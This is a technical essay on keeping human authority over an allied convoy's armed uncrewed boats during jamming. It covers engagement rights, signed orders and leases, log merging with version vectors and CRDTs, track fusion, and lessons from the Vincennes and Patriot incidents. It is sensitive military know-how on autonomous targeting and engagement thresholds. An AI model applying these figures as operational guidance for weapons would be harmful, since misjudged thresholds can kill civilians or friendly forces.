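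With those numbers, even a classifier that recognised all nine missiles and mistook only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile would give about four false warnings, so nearly a third of its warnings would be wrong. During the war, Patriot batteries fired on two friendly aircraft and killed three people. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put the share of engagements that hit friendly forces at 18 per cent, which matches two out of eleven.

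Most of the remedies have an equivalent for the convoy.

| What went wrong in 2003 | Remedy that the reviewers recommended | Equivalent for the convoy |
|---|---|---|
| The Tornado's identification equipment failed without a warning | Test it after every take-off; make the cockpit warning cover every kind of failure | The boats test their identification replies to each other after leaving port and repeat the test until the link fails |
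| The battery lacked codes and a wider picture | Better sharing between air defence systems | Load both states' codes before sailing; a boat that lacks them may not fire |
| Flight routes ignored the Patriot batteries' positions | Closer planning of airspace; safe corridors for returning aircraft | Agree on lanes for boats that rejoin the convoy |
| The crew trusted a largely automatic system | More oversight and control by operators | An officer on a merchant ship, if one is within reach |

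The UK Ministry of Defence reported in May 2004 that the British recommendations were being put into effect. In December 2004 the U.S. Army announced changes to Patriot's hardware, software and tactics. Although the British and American investigators shared information, Britain could order changes only to its own aircraft and procedures. The board could only recommend that British liaison officers follow up on the American side.

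State A's boats could make the same mistake with State B's. The convoy order lets them attack uncrewed attack craft that are closing on the convoy. A State B boat from the other group that loses its identification equipment and tries to rejoin at minute 30 could look like one, because it is also small, uncrewed and heading for the merchant ships. Its last known position is little help, because it could have travelled 18.5 kilometres in 20 minutes at 30 knots. A boat that enters by an agreed lane at an agreed speed gives the others a second way to recognise it.

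### Asking and deciding

*Federated Single-Agent Robotics* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for robots that need each other's help, such as when one robot carries a package, another opens a secured door for it and a third inspects the destination. It separates four kinds of authority. Request authority lets a robot ask another for something, and execution authority lets the other robot do it. Override authority determines whether a request may interrupt the other robot's own plans, and audit authority determines what the robots must record.

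A robot that is allowed to send requests to another cannot force it to comply. The receiving robot checks each request against its own rules and can accept, defer, negotiate or refuse. This suits a coalition because State A's boats can work with State B's without commanding them.

| Request | May the boat make it? | How the other boat responds |
|---|---|---|
| A1 asks B1 to block an attacker | Yes | B1 decides under State B's rules |
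| A1 asks B1 to fire | No | B1 would refuse, because its officer has not approved |
| B1 asks A1 to fire | Only if State B allows such requests | A1 decides under its own order, lease and engagement right |
| B1 asks A1 to break off because B1 sees people aboard the target | Yes, with override authority | A1 breaks off |

Authority also doesn't pass along a chain of requests. A1 may ask B1 for help, and B1 may ask A2, but this gives A1 no authority over A2. Each boat has to check each request separately. Otherwise a State A boat with no right to engage could send A2 a request to fire by way of B1, and A2 might take it as a request from State B.

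Two of Qin and colleagues' rules need changing for weapons. The first lets a withdrawal of authority take effect at the next request, without interrupting an action already under way. That is reasonable for a robot opening a door, but a boat should break off an attack if it still can. The second lets the check on combined rules return "review", which sends the question to a person. A boat that has lost communications must treat that result, too, as a refusal.

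In tests, the design produced fewer conflicts over authority and fewer rule violations than designs that divide each robot into several software agents. The tests compared ways of building robots, so they are only indirect evidence about allies with different rules.

### Whether State B's reports may trigger State A's fire

Suppose A1's sensors give 90 per cent confidence that an approaching vessel is an attack craft, so A1 is not allowed to fire. B1, which has a better view, also labels the vessel an attack craft. If B1's software correctly labels 95 per cent of attack craft, mislabels 5 per cent of other vessels as attack craft, and makes its errors independently of A1's, A1's confidence rises to 99.4 per cent. A1 is now allowed to fire, and it does so because of State B's report.

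The argument for allowing this is that State B restricted its boats' use of force but left them free to report. A1 still checks its own order, and State A is responsible for the attack. Withholding the report could also make mistakes more likely, as the isolated Patriot crew's case suggests.

The argument against is that State B would be helping to choose targets without its officer's approval, which the caveat was meant to prevent. There is also a legal risk, since Goddard notes that a state may share responsibility if it aids another state's unlawful act. Under the UN International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, this applies only if the assisting state knows the circumstances and the act would also be unlawful if it committed the act itself. If A1 lawfully attacks a real attack craft, there is no unlawful act to aid. The risk is greater if State B knows that State A's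 boats have been firing on fishing vessels and keeps sending them reports.

A reasonable compromise is to let A1 use B1's report to decide where to look, but require it to reach 95 per cent with its own sensors before firing. At 90 per cent, A1 keeps blocking until it gets a better view. This gives up some protection, and it doesn't fully answer the objection, since A1 might never have found the craft without B1. State B therefore has to decide before sailing how its reports may be used. Its boats can attach a signed label to each report, such as "warning only", "may direct sensors" or "may support an attack", and State A's checking devices can enforce the label. For this to work, A1 has to record which reports contributed to each track.

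A1 should act on a report against firing regardless of the label. For example, if B1 reports seeing people aboard the target, A1 should break off. An enemy who captured a State B boat could exploit this by reporting people aboard every attacker. State A's boats may therefore need to ignore a boat if its reports repeatedly conflict with what their own cameras show.

### One rule for everyone or one for each state

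| Choice | Who may fire while cut off | If State B's four boats are cut off alone |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the strictest rule to all | Nobody | They are unarmed in effect |
| Keep each state's rules | The six State A boats with rights | They are unarmed in effect |
| Agree on shared rules beforehand | Any boat with a right | They can fire if they hold rights |

Applying the strictest rule to every boat is the easiest approach to program and explain, but here it would let an enemy disarm the whole escort by jamming its communications. The approach works better for prohibitions that do little to hinder the mission. For example, if State A's boats must keep 500 metres from civilians and State B's must keep 700, all the boats can keep 700.

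Shared rules could give the convoy the best protection. For example, State B's officer might approve force in advance against any craft attacking a crewed ship, but only until minute 30. Two of State B's boats could then carry these rights and pass them to State A's boats in the same group before minute 30. But State B may refuse, and the allies can't negotiate during the jamming.

Since State B has refused in this example, the best remaining choice is for each state to keep its own rules. The commander should station every State B boat near an armed State A boat, so that jamming is less likely to leave a group unable to fire. If A1 is damaged, it can pass its right only to another State A boat. B1 may relay the message, but its software must prevent it from holding the right.

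Either state may also withdraw. If State B decides to leave at minute 25, its boats won't receive the order, so their participation needs its own lease. When that lease expires, they should signal to the group that they are leaving, hand over their patrol sectors and exit by an agreed lane. If they stopped replying instead, the other boats might classify them as sunk or hostile. If State A withdrew, the group would lose all six engagement rights.

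The two states can enforce these powers through the signatures each order requires. A State B boat would accept a patrol order signed by the convoy commander alone, but an order to use force would also need the signature of State B's officer. An order to stop would need only one of the two signatures.

### NATO standards and AUKUS trials

NATO has written technical standards, called STANAGs, for operating another state's uncrewed systems. The current edition of *STANAG 4586* (2017) covers control stations for uncrewed aircraft and defines five levels of access, from receiving an aircraft's data second-hand to launching and recovering it. State B could grant State A a low level of access to its boats' sensors and withhold control of the boats.

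A newer standard, STANAG 4817, covers uncrewed systems in the air, on land and at sea. *Interoperability Technology Demonstrations*, from NATO's maritime research centre (CMRE), describes tests in Portugal in September 2025. More than 200 vehicles and sensors connected, and the centre's software processed several thousand messages a minute. The systems sent their positions, courses and tracks to NATO's command software. According to Navy Leaders' *REPMUS 2025 and Dynamic Messenger Taking Giant Strides Towards NATO Interoperability*, the standard was still in development and would also cover giving systems new tasks during a mission. Such a standard lets State B's boat process an order from State A, but State B still decides whether the boat should carry it out.

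Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States have run more ambitious trials under AUKUS, their defence partnership, that depended on a working communications link. In October 2024, operators in Australia and the United States controlled systems off each other's coasts (Australian Department of Defence, *Capability achievements*). In July 2025, operators in Australia controlled *Excalibur*, a British uncrewed submarine, from more than 10,000 miles away (Royal Navy, 2025) and handed control back to Britain (Australian Department of Defence, *AUKUS partners make waves*, 2025).

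The AUKUS trial closest to the convoy's problem is TORVICE, held in South Australia in late 2023. Unarmed British and American robotic ground vehicles represented missile launchers and other vehicles. Australian scientists attacked them with electronic warfare, lasers and interference with navigation and timing (Australian Department of Defence, 2024). The vehicles carried out many missions, such as scouting routes, according to the UK government's *AUKUS trial advances AI and autonomy collaboration*. The aim was to find and fix weaknesses. The governments published no success rates.

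In March 2026 the AUKUS partners shared mission and sensor data through a common command hub during a British army experiment. The Royal Navy's *AUKUS nations to build on last year's successes* (2026) lists common command software, a common baseline for autonomy and a joint test environment among the year's aims. In October 2026, off San Diego, the British company DAS demonstrated software that divides tasks among underwater vehicles. Newsroom America's *UK Defence Firms Showcase Underwater Tech at AUKUS Maritime Big Play* (2026) reports DAS's claim that the software makes the vehicles more reliable when communications are degraded or denied, but includes no measurements.

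On September 13, 2026, *Excalibur* launched an unarmed American Mk 48 torpedo at a test range in Scotland. *The first Signature Project under Pillar 2 making headway* (Rafidiarimanda, 2026) describes the launch as a proof of concept for the connection between weapon and vehicle. If allies arm each other's vehicles, the weapon and the vehicle may each come with a caveat, and the checking device has to enforce both.

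### Sharing data, models and keys

Allies may be willing to share a track but not the raw video behind it, which could reveal how good their sensors are. State A then has little basis for judging State B's confidence figures. If State B's software reports 95 per cent confidence but is right only 85 per cent of the time, State A's boats will fire too readily. The states can test both systems on the same recordings before sailing and share the error rates without sharing the software.

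Allies can also share the AI models themselves. In the first AUKUS AI trial, in April 2023, the partners exchanged models between uncrewed aircraft and retrained them in flight, according to InnovationAus' *AUKUS Pillar II*. This could help a group adapt to a new kind of attack craft. But if both states' boats run the same model, B1's report is much weaker confirmation for A1. Retraining during a mission also produces a version that neither state has approved, so boats with engagement rights should keep the version they sailed with.

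Each state can keep its secret signing keys and give its ally only the public ones. Encrypted identification codes are harder to protect, because both states' boats must share the secret to recognise each other. An enemy who captures one boat may be able to extract the codes and pose as a friend. The allies should therefore load codes made only for this operation that expire when it ends.

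## Merging records and tracks when the link returns

When the convoy's link returns at minute 50, the ship and the two groups hold three different accounts of the past 40 minutes. The groups watched different stretches of water, and where they watched the same craft they may have judged it differently. The commander will rely on the combined record before letting any boat fire again, so the software has to build it in a safe order:

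1. Check the identity of each boat that reports.
2. Exchange the log entries that each side lacks.
3. Work out which entries their authors made in knowledge of which others.
4. Merge the entries that cannot conflict.
5. Show the rest to people.

The commander's cancellation goes out before any merging starts, because a boat can check one signed order much faster than it can exchange 40 minutes of logs.

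### Checking the boats and exchanging logs

The enemy has had 40 minutes to record the boats' transmissions or capture a boat. To rule out replayed messages, the ship sends each boat a new random number, which the boat signs and returns. Each boat also signs and numbers its log entries as it writes them, so its neighbours can safely pass them on.

Every boat needs its own key so that an investigator can tell which boat fired. In *MELD*, Lovén, Sauvola and colleagues (2026) present a protocol that lets separate AI agents merge what each has learned. The agents share one key, and the researchers acknowledge that a shared key proves only that some member of the group wrote an entry.

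Sending complete logs would waste capacity on a link that may soon fail again. In MELD, agents first exchange short digests of their records, and each then requests only the entries it lacks. Lovén and colleagues simulated 12 agents on a network that lost 10 per cent of messages. Without digests, agreement between the agents fell to about 12 per cent. One round of digests restored it to 100 per cent and used about 34 kilobytes, though the test records were much smaller than the convoy's logs would be. The method can recover an entry only if at least one reachable agent still has it. The boats should therefore copy important entries to their neighbours while they are cut off, in case the boat that wrote them sinks.

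### Which report came first

Timestamps are the obvious way to order the entries, and they are good evidence of when something happened if the boats' clocks were set before sailing. But they don't reliably show what an entry's author knew at the time.

Suppose both groups are following track 14 when the jamming starts. At minute 31 a boat in the group of five passes close to it, sees nets and two people on deck, and labels it a fishing vessel. At minute 33 the group of seven, watching from four kilometres away, labels it an attack craft. If the software keeps whichever report has the latest timestamp, it keeps "attack craft" and discards the report of people on deck. Every boat then holds the same record, and nobody gets a warning that the groups disagreed. If one boat's clock runs 20 minutes fast, the problem is worse, because that boat's reports will override most conflicting ones.

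A version vector avoids the problem by counting updates instead of comparing times. For each group, it lists how many of that group's updates whoever wrote a record had seen. Suppose that before the split, boats now in the group of seven had updated track 14 three times, and boats now in the group of five had updated it twice. Both groups start with the vector (3, 2).

| Report on track 14 | Vector | Compared with the group of seven's report |
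|---|---|---|
| Group of seven, minute 33: attack craft | (4, 2) | – |
| Group of five, minute 31: fishing vessel | (3, 3) | Conflict: each vector is higher in one place |
| If the group of five had first received the other report | (4, 3) | Later: no number is lower and one is higher |

One record may replace another only if none of its numbers is lower and at least one is higher. Records with the vectors (4, 2) and (3, 3) cannot replace each other, which means each group wrote its report without seeing the other's, so the software has to keep both. In practice the vector needs a number for the ship and for each boat, because nobody knows beforehand which groups will form, but that is only 13 numbers for the convoy.

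The same method can establish what a boat had received when it fired. If A1 attacks at minute 28, whoever judges the attack needs both the clock, which shows that it came three minutes after the cancellation, and A1's vector, which shows that the cancellation had not reached the boat.

Keeping the record with the latest timestamp is safe when only one party writes the data. Fielding and colleagues use this rule for their satellites' shared catalogue of orbiting objects, where every update comes from the ground. They emulated 66 satellites and sent them one update. Contacting each satellite directly took 66 uplinks and 330 seconds, with five seconds between contacts. Having the satellites pass the update along took one uplink, 65 messages between satellites and less than five seconds. Satellites dropped any update older than the one they held, which reduced traffic when several updates arrived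 close together.

The experiment used a fixed network that lost almost no messages and never split. Fielding and colleagues also consider agreement methods necessary when software changes something physical, but leave them for future work. The convoy could use their approach for the merchant ships' planned route, which only the commander's staff may change, but not for target labels, which any boat may write.

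### Records that merge safely

Some records can merge correctly in any order. *Designing a commutative replicated data type* (2007) proposed building shared data so that simultaneous changes always give the same result. In 2011 Marc Shapiro and colleagues set out general conditions for such data, which they called conflict-free replicated data types (CRDTs). *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types* (Preguiça, Baquero and Shapiro, 2018) defines them by two properties: anyone can change a copy without coordinating with the other copies, and any two copies that have received the same changes reach the same state.

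For copies that merge by exchanging their whole contents, the merge operation has to meet three conditions:

- Order doesn't matter: merging A with B gives the same result as merging B with A.
- Grouping doesn't matter: merging A with B and then with C gives the same result as merging A with the merger of B and C.
- Repetition doesn't matter: merging A with A gives A.

*ConflictSync* (2025) adds the condition that local changes between merges may only move a record forward. The simplest example is a set that can grow but never shrink, where merging two sets means combining everything in both.

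Suppose the group of seven has recorded that A4 and A5 each used an engagement right, and the group of five has recorded that A1 used one. The merged set is {A1, A4, A5}, so the force has used three of its six rights. The total is still three if a poor link delivers the group of five's set twice. If each group kept only a count, adding the counts would give three, but a repeated message would raise the total to four. Keeping the larger count instead would give two, which is one too few.

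A boat cannot delete its mistaken entry from such a set, because the next merge would bring it back, so it has to add a correction. This is also better for investigators, who can see both the mistake and when the boat corrected it.

In MELD, a claim's status can move only in one direction, from active to deprecated, overruled and finally revoked. To settle the status of a disputed claim, agents add status changes to a growing set, merge their sets, and use the status that is furthest along.

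To test recovery from a split, Lovén and colleagues ran three agents on separate computers and cut one off from the other two. Each side changed the status of the same claim without telling the other. The researchers then delivered both changes to all three agents, in a random order for each. The agents agreed afterwards in 30 of 30 trials. When each agent kept the change that reached it last, they agreed in 11 of 30. Luck accounts for most of those 11, since three agents that each receive two different changes in random order will all finish on the same one a quarter of the time.

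Agreement is mathematically guaranteed once every change has arrived, although thirty successes alone would be consistent with a true success rate as low as about 90 per cent. The researchers created the split by withholding messages rather than jamming a radio, so the trials show little about how quickly changes would arrive at sea. The rule their method beat was also weak. A timestamp rule like the satellites' would also have produced agreement in every trial, though it would still have discarded one of the changes.

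In another of their tests, agents that stored every authentic change and decided later which ones counted reached the same result in all 200 random delivery orders. Agents that judged each change as it arrived, using what they knew at that moment, split about evenly between two results. A boat in the convoy should therefore store every properly signed entry, including those that look outdated, and judge them only when it has the full set.

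Records can merge without conflict and still be wrong, for example if both groups' software mistakes the same trawler for an attack craft. CRDTs can also hide a disagreement because, as *Semantic Conflict Model for Collaborative Data Structures* (2026) points out, they do not represent conflicts explicitly. The designer has to add a way to represent them. MELD keeps both sides of any contradiction it detects and does not choose between them. The convoy's software can likewise attach both labels to track 14 and hold fire on it until a person decides.

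Checking flagged conflicts takes people's time. On a sample of 48 pairs of ordinary statements, MELD's detector found all eight real contradictions but also raised 13 false alarms. Detection should be more accurate when boats use labels from a fixed list than when software compares sentences. Even so, a designer should count the false alarms, because an officer who sees too many will start dismissing alarms unread.

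### Merging two estimates of one position

Position estimates need a different method because each one combines many sightings. A tracker outputs a variance with each estimate, which is the expected squared error. Suppose each of two groups estimates a craft's position along one line with a variance of 4. The standard way to combine the two estimates assumes their errors are independent and adds the inverse variances: 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, so the merged variance is 2.

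But if both groups are still relying on the same radar report from minute 10, merging their tracks adds no information, and the variance should stay at 4. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026) lists other ways errors become linked, such as robots observing the same thing, using the same model of how it moves, or relaying each other's reports.

Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann introduced a cautious alternative in 1997 called covariance intersection. For two estimates with variances *A* and *B*, the merged variance *P* is given by

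1/*P* = *w*/*A* + (1 − *w*)/*B*,

where *w* is a weight between 0 and 1. Because the weights add up to one, the method never counts the same information twice. With both variances at 4, the result is 4 for any *w*.

The table compares the two methods when the software averages the two positions. In the middle row, the shared report and each group's new sighting all have a variance of 8.

| What the two estimates have in common | Actual variance of the average | Standard method | Covariance intersection |
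|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| The report from minute 10, with one new sighting each | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Everything | 4 | 2 | 4 |

Covariance intersection is never overconfident here, but it wastes information when the estimates are independent. It is more useful in two dimensions. Suppose one group knows a craft's north–south position well (variance 4) but its east–west position badly (variance 100), and the other group has the reverse. With equal weights, covariance intersection gives a variance of about 7.7 in both directions, far better than 100. The standard method, which assumes independence, would give about 3.8.

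If the information that the estimates share is known exactly, the software can subtract it. *State Estimation* (2026) describes this method. For the middle row, it gives 1/4 + 1/4 − 1/8 = 3/8, or a variance of about 2.7. Often only part of the shared information is known, and *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion* (Ajgl and Straka, 2024) describes such cases as still under active research.

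*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends that, where possible, machines exchange the new information in each measurement instead of finished estimates. The boats could give every sighting its own number and merge them all into one growing set, so that each sighting counts only once. This takes more bandwidth, so the boats might do it only for craft they may have to attack.

Overconfidence matters most just before a use of force. Suppose distances are in units of 50 metres, so a variance of 4 means a typical error of 100 metres. The merged record puts a possible target 650 metres from a fishing vessel, and the order forbids force if the vessel is within 500 metres of the target. If the true variance is 4 and the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that the vessel is within that limit is about 7 per cent. Software that uses a variance of 2 will put the chance below 2 per cent.

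Double counting has a larger effect on identity. Suppose both groups started with even odds that a vessel was an attack craft, and a report from minute 10 raised the probability to 90 per cent. They keep that figure for 40 minutes. Software that treats the two figures as independent will multiply odds of 9 to 1 by 9 to 1 and get 81 to 1, or 98.8 per cent. The vessel now passes the order's 95 per cent threshold, and even the stricter 98 per cent one, without any new evidence.

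### One craft with two numbers, or two with one

Before merging two tracks, the software has to establish that they belong to the same object. The maritime tracking system does this before it applies covariance intersection. Matching is hardest for craft that appeared during the split, because they have no shared number.

If one craft has two track numbers, the force may count two attackers and send two boats to engage them. The software can compare the tracks' positions, courses and speeds at the same moment, but position alone is weak evidence that two tracks are the same craft. If each position estimate has a typical error of 100 metres, the typical error in the distance between them is about 141 metres. A gate (the maximum distance allowed for a match) set at three times that would accept any pair of tracks within about 420 metres of each other, which could include several boats in a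 fishing fleet.

It is more dangerous for two craft to share a track number, because a commander who asks about track 21 may get an accurate answer about the wrong vessel, with nothing in the answer to indicate the mistake.

### The track number in the *Vincennes* shooting

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. *Vincennes* had first tracked the airliner as number 4474, while the frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away, tracked it as 4131. The ships' computers shared tracks over a data link. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study*, *Vincennes* dropped its own number and adopted the one from *Sides*.

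The merger had worked so far, since the aircraft now had a single number. But the system then assigned 4474 to a US Navy jet over the Gulf of Oman. *The Fog of War*, a Navy history (Cox, 2018), recounts that Captain Will Rogers of *Vincennes* asked about 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots. The Navy jet was doing so as it returned to its carrier, but the airliner was climbing at about 380 knots.

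The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that no two aircraft had carried track number 4131 at once, and concluded that no "track crossover problem" had occurred. But Cox describes a different error, in which two aircraft carried track number 4474 one after the other. The inquiry's timeline supports his account, because it shows a crew member calling up 4474 about two minutes before the launch and getting an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots.

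The investigators blamed the false reports of a descent mainly on stress. They thought the crew had unconsciously fitted the data to the attack they expected, or that someone had confused range with altitude. Dotterway (1992) reanalysed the evidence in a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*. He concluded that the most significant cause was the failure to distinguish between two aircraft, and that stress was less important.

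The track number does not explain the whole disaster. The crew had already labelled the airliner an Iranian F-14 fighter, after an operator matched it with a military identification signal that probably came from an aircraft on the ground. Most of the reports of a descent came after Rogers had announced that he would fire at 20 miles. His ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, the airliner did not answer warnings, and he had less than four minutes to decide. Cox also reports that *Vincennes* had entered Iranian waters while chasing the gunboats, and that some other officers blamed Rogers's aggressiveness. The captain of *Sides* judged the aircraft harmless but did not tell *Vincennes*, because he assumed the cruiser had better information.

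Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the altitude report alone had settled the matter. He may be right, but a correct report that the aircraft was climbing was one of the few things that could still have made Rogers doubt the label. The reused track number probably helped make a suspected fighter appear to be attacking.

The convoy can prevent this error with little effort. Each new track number should include the name of the boat that created it, such as A6-1, and no boat should reuse a number during the operation. When the software links two numbers, a search for either should bring up the same craft. Any answer about a track should state its position, so that a commander asking about a vessel two kilometres away notices if the answer concerns one 20 kilometres away. A boat whose label differs from the group's should report the difference automatically,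 and its software should not treat the group's label as correct by default.

### The convoy's merged log

The log below combines the records of the ship, the group of seven (A4 to A8, B3 and B4) and the group of five (A1 to A3, B1 and B2). The fifth attack craft, which appeared at minute 15, has a separate number in each group.

| Minute | Recorded by | Entry | What software may settle | What people must decide |
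|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Both groups | The same radar report on track 14 | Keep one copy | Nothing |
| 15 | A6 and A2 | A new attack craft, numbered A6-1 by one group and A2-1 by the other | Suggest that the numbers belong to one craft, because position and course match | Whether they do, since attacks followed |
| 20 | A4 | Attacks a craft the commander had selected | Count one right as used | Whether the attack was justified |
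| 22 | A5 | Begins an attack on A6-1, then falls silent | Count one right as used | Whether the attack took place, and what happened to A5 |
| 25 | Ship | Cancels the authority to use force | Establish that neither group received it | Nothing |
| 28 | A1 | Attacks A2-1 | Count one right as used; establish that A1 had not received the cancellation | Whether the attack was justified |
| 31 and 33 | B2 and A7 | Track 14 is a fishing vessel; track 14 is an attack craft | Keep both labels and hold fire | Which label is right |
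| 70 | A8 | A position report that reached the ship at minute 50 | Place it by its version vector and mark the clock as faulty | How far to trust A8's other times |

The software can establish that the force has used three rights and has three left, but not how many craft the boats attacked. If A5 sank A6-1 at minute 22, A1 must have attacked a different vessel six minutes later, and the suggested match between the two numbers is wrong. If A5 missed or never fired, both boats may have targeted the same craft. The software can show that the entries fit together in more than one way, but somebody has to look at A1's camera recordings, and perhaps search the water, to find out what A1 hit.

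## Returning decisions to people when the link returns

The merged log records every order, but that record isn't enough to determine which order should prevail if two people claimed command during the split. Suppose an officer on a merchant ship can still reach the group of five. The officer hears nothing from the commander's ship, assumes it has sunk, takes command and cancels the commander's signing key. The commander, fearing that the enemy has boarded the merchant ship, cancels the officer's key. At minute 50 the log contains both cancellations, each with a valid signature.

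In *ERA*, Dougal (2026) analyses the same problem in group messaging, where two administrators remove each other while out of contact. If the more senior one always wins, nobody can remove a senior administrator who turns hostile. If the software decides by timestamp or message number, a cheat can adjust a message until it wins. An administrator who has received a removal notice can also pretend not to have seen it and send one in return. This leaves the same record as an honest delay would, so no rule based on the record alone can be fair in both cases.

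Dougal's solution is an outside arbiter that both sides trust. The arbiter regularly publishes a list of the latest messages it has received, and any message missing from the list counts as later, even if its sender says it came earlier. For the convoy, the arbiter should be a person, such as a duty officer at a headquarters ashore. Until the arbiter decides, either claimant may stop the boats from using force, but neither may authorise it.

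### The order of steps

Once the commander is known, control should return in this order:

1. The boats start no new engagements, even if their lease is still running.
2. The ship sends cancellations and new limits.
3. The boats report what force they have used and which rights remain.
4. An officer confirms the situation.
5. The commander issues fresh authority, if it is still needed.

The boats first hold fire because a cancellation may be seconds away. With a 30-minute lease, their authority to fire would already have lapsed by minute 40, but with a 50-minute lease they would still be armed. An enemy could exploit the hold by briefly letting the link return. If no order arrives within about ten seconds, the hold should end and the boats should return to their cut-off rules. An attack craft at 40 knots covers about 200 metres in ten seconds. The designer should also limit how often an intermittent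 link can trigger a hold.

When the link returns, cancellations go out before the boats send their reports. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, a cancellation that reaches the enforcement chip stops the aircraft from acting under its mission plan, even if no one has reviewed the aircraft's records. The boats' first reports should be short, covering engagements, damage, missing boats and people in the water, and the full logs can follow.

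The commander should issue a new order rather than renew the old one, because a renewal would carry forward assumptions from minute 0. The new order needs its own number, limits and expiry time. It may allow fewer than the three engagements that remain under the old order.

### Which orders survive the merger

The two sides may have given conflicting orders while the link was down. A cautious rule is to keep any prohibition that either side issued, keep a permission only if both sides still hold it, and use the stricter value where numerical limits differ.

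| Action or limit | Commander's orders | Merchant-ship officer's orders | After the merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block an attacker | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Jam an attacker | Permitted | Forbidden since minute 30 | Forbidden |
| Use force against attack craft | Forbidden since minute 25 | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Distance from civilians when using force | 500 metres | 700 metres | 700 metres |

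Database designers already use both parts of this rule. *ACGreGate* (Weber and Bieniusa, 2018) describes access control built for a student management system. If two people change a user's permissions without seeing each other's change, the software keeps only the permissions that appear in both versions. *Remove-Win* (2019) describes data types in which removing an item erases every change made before the removal or concurrently with it. The item can return only if somebody adds it again afterwards. Under this rule, a renewal that the officer signed at minute 26, before hearing of the cancellation, would not restore the boats' authority.

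Keeping whichever message arrives last is much less safe. Lovén and colleagues applied one set of conflicting changes in many different orders. The agents ended up with 24 different outcomes under that rule, and some decisions to overrule a claim were lost. The commander's cancellation could be lost in the same way.

The cautious rule can also block a defence that everyone wants. Suppose the officer forbids force in the northern zone at minute 30 because a ferry is crossing it. The ferry leaves at minute 38, but the officer's radio fails before the officer can lift the ban. At minute 53 the commander issues fresh authority for the marked area without mentioning the ban, so the ban still applies. Two minutes later an attack craft comes through the northern zone, 1,800 metres from a merchant ship. The commander has about 63 seconds to find the ban, learn the reason for it, check that the ferry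 has gone and lift the ban. Otherwise the boats can only block the attack craft's path, because the officer's ban on jamming also still applies, and people on the merchant ship may die.

Letting bans expire automatically would reduce this danger, but a ban could then lapse while the ferry was still there. Each ban should instead have an author, a reason and a review time, and the commander should see every ban still in force before fresh authority goes out. Under the five-to-one ratio used earlier to set leases, the commander should lift the ban only if at least 83 per cent sure that the ferry has left. Legal prohibitions, such as the ban on attacking civilians, have no review time.

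### Sorting the engagements

The commander also has to judge the force the boats have already used. The classes below assume a 30-minute lease that the ship last renewed at minute 10.

| Class | Test | Convoy example |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised | Before the cancellation and within the order's limits | A4's attack at minute 20; A5's at minute 22, if it took place |
| Overtaken | After the cancellation, but within the lease and the order's limits | A1's attack at minute 28 |
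| Unauthorised | After the lease expired, or outside the order's limits | An attack at minute 43, or on a crewed vessel |

Authorised engagements go to an ordinary review, which still has to ask whether each attack was lawful and hit the right target.

In an overtaken engagement, the boat worked as designed, so the review should focus on the length of the lease and what the commander could have foreseen. If a ceasefire prompted the cancellation, the commander should tell the other side about A1's attack at once, so that it doesn't mistake the attack for a deliberate breach. If a fishing fleet prompted it, the first task is to look for survivors. The Second Geneva Convention of 1949 requires the parties to search for shipwrecked and wounded people after every engagement.

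An unauthorised engagement means that a safeguard failed or somebody tampered with the boat. Neither that boat nor others running the same software should get new authority until investigators find the cause. This could disarm all of State A's boats, so the commander may need to bring in a crewed warship or turn the convoy back.

A1's attack could still move into this class. If A1's recordings show that it hit a fishing boat, the order never permitted the attack, even if its software passed every check.

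*GUARDTs* (Kuessner, Mogk and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar division for documents that several people edit on their own devices. In its example, Alice cancels Eve's access after a thief steals Eve's tablet. The software keeps edits that Alice had received before she cancelled. It undoes an edit she had not yet received if the person who made it did not know of the cancellation. An edit made by someone who knew of the cancellation never counts.

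This rule would not distinguish A4's attack from A1's, because the commander had received neither report before cancelling. The convoy therefore also has to use the boats' clocks. Kuessner and colleagues designed their rule to stop a dishonest member from backdating an edit to escape a cancellation. A captured boat could backdate an attack in the same way, so investigators should compare its times with its neighbours' logs.

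### Why an engagement has no compensating action

The document software can accept an edit now and undo it later. For longer jobs, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga in 1987. A saga divides a job into steps and gives each step a compensating action that reverses its effect. If a step fails, the software runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order. For example, a travel agent's software might book a flight and a hire car, then find no hotel room. It would cancel the car and then the flight. This may not restore the starting point exactly, since the airline may keep a fee.

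Many of the boats' actions have compensating actions, such as giving back a patrol sector, switching off a jammer or returning an engagement right received from another boat. No action can reverse a sinking or bring back the people it kills, though rescue, medical care and payments to families can reduce or acknowledge the harm.

The designer should therefore make the use of force the last step in the boat's sequence. The boat first claims the target, records the right, checks its lease and lines up the attack, and it can abandon the attack after any of these steps. Once it fires a weapon that it cannot recall, no later order can change the outcome.

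### How people resume supervision

The officer who confirms the situation at minute 50 has been without reports for 40 minutes. Experiments usually involve much shorter interruptions, so they probably understate the difficulty.

The closest experiment to the convoy is a small one, reported by Scott, Mercier and colleagues in *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2006). Nine students each supervised four simulated uncrewed aircraft. The researchers sent each student to another room six times, for about two minutes each time. On returning, students without help noticed 75 per cent of the critical events they had missed, while those with a timeline of past events noticed 90 per cent. Selecting an event on the timeline showed the map as it had been at that moment. This tended to get students back to work faster than an animated replay did when decisions were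 complicated, but the extra information seemed to slow them down when decisions were simple. Several students found the timeline cluttered.

*Supervisory level interruption recovery in time critical control* (2014), a later experiment with a simulated team and a mission commander, also found that such help made recovery from interruptions faster and more accurate.

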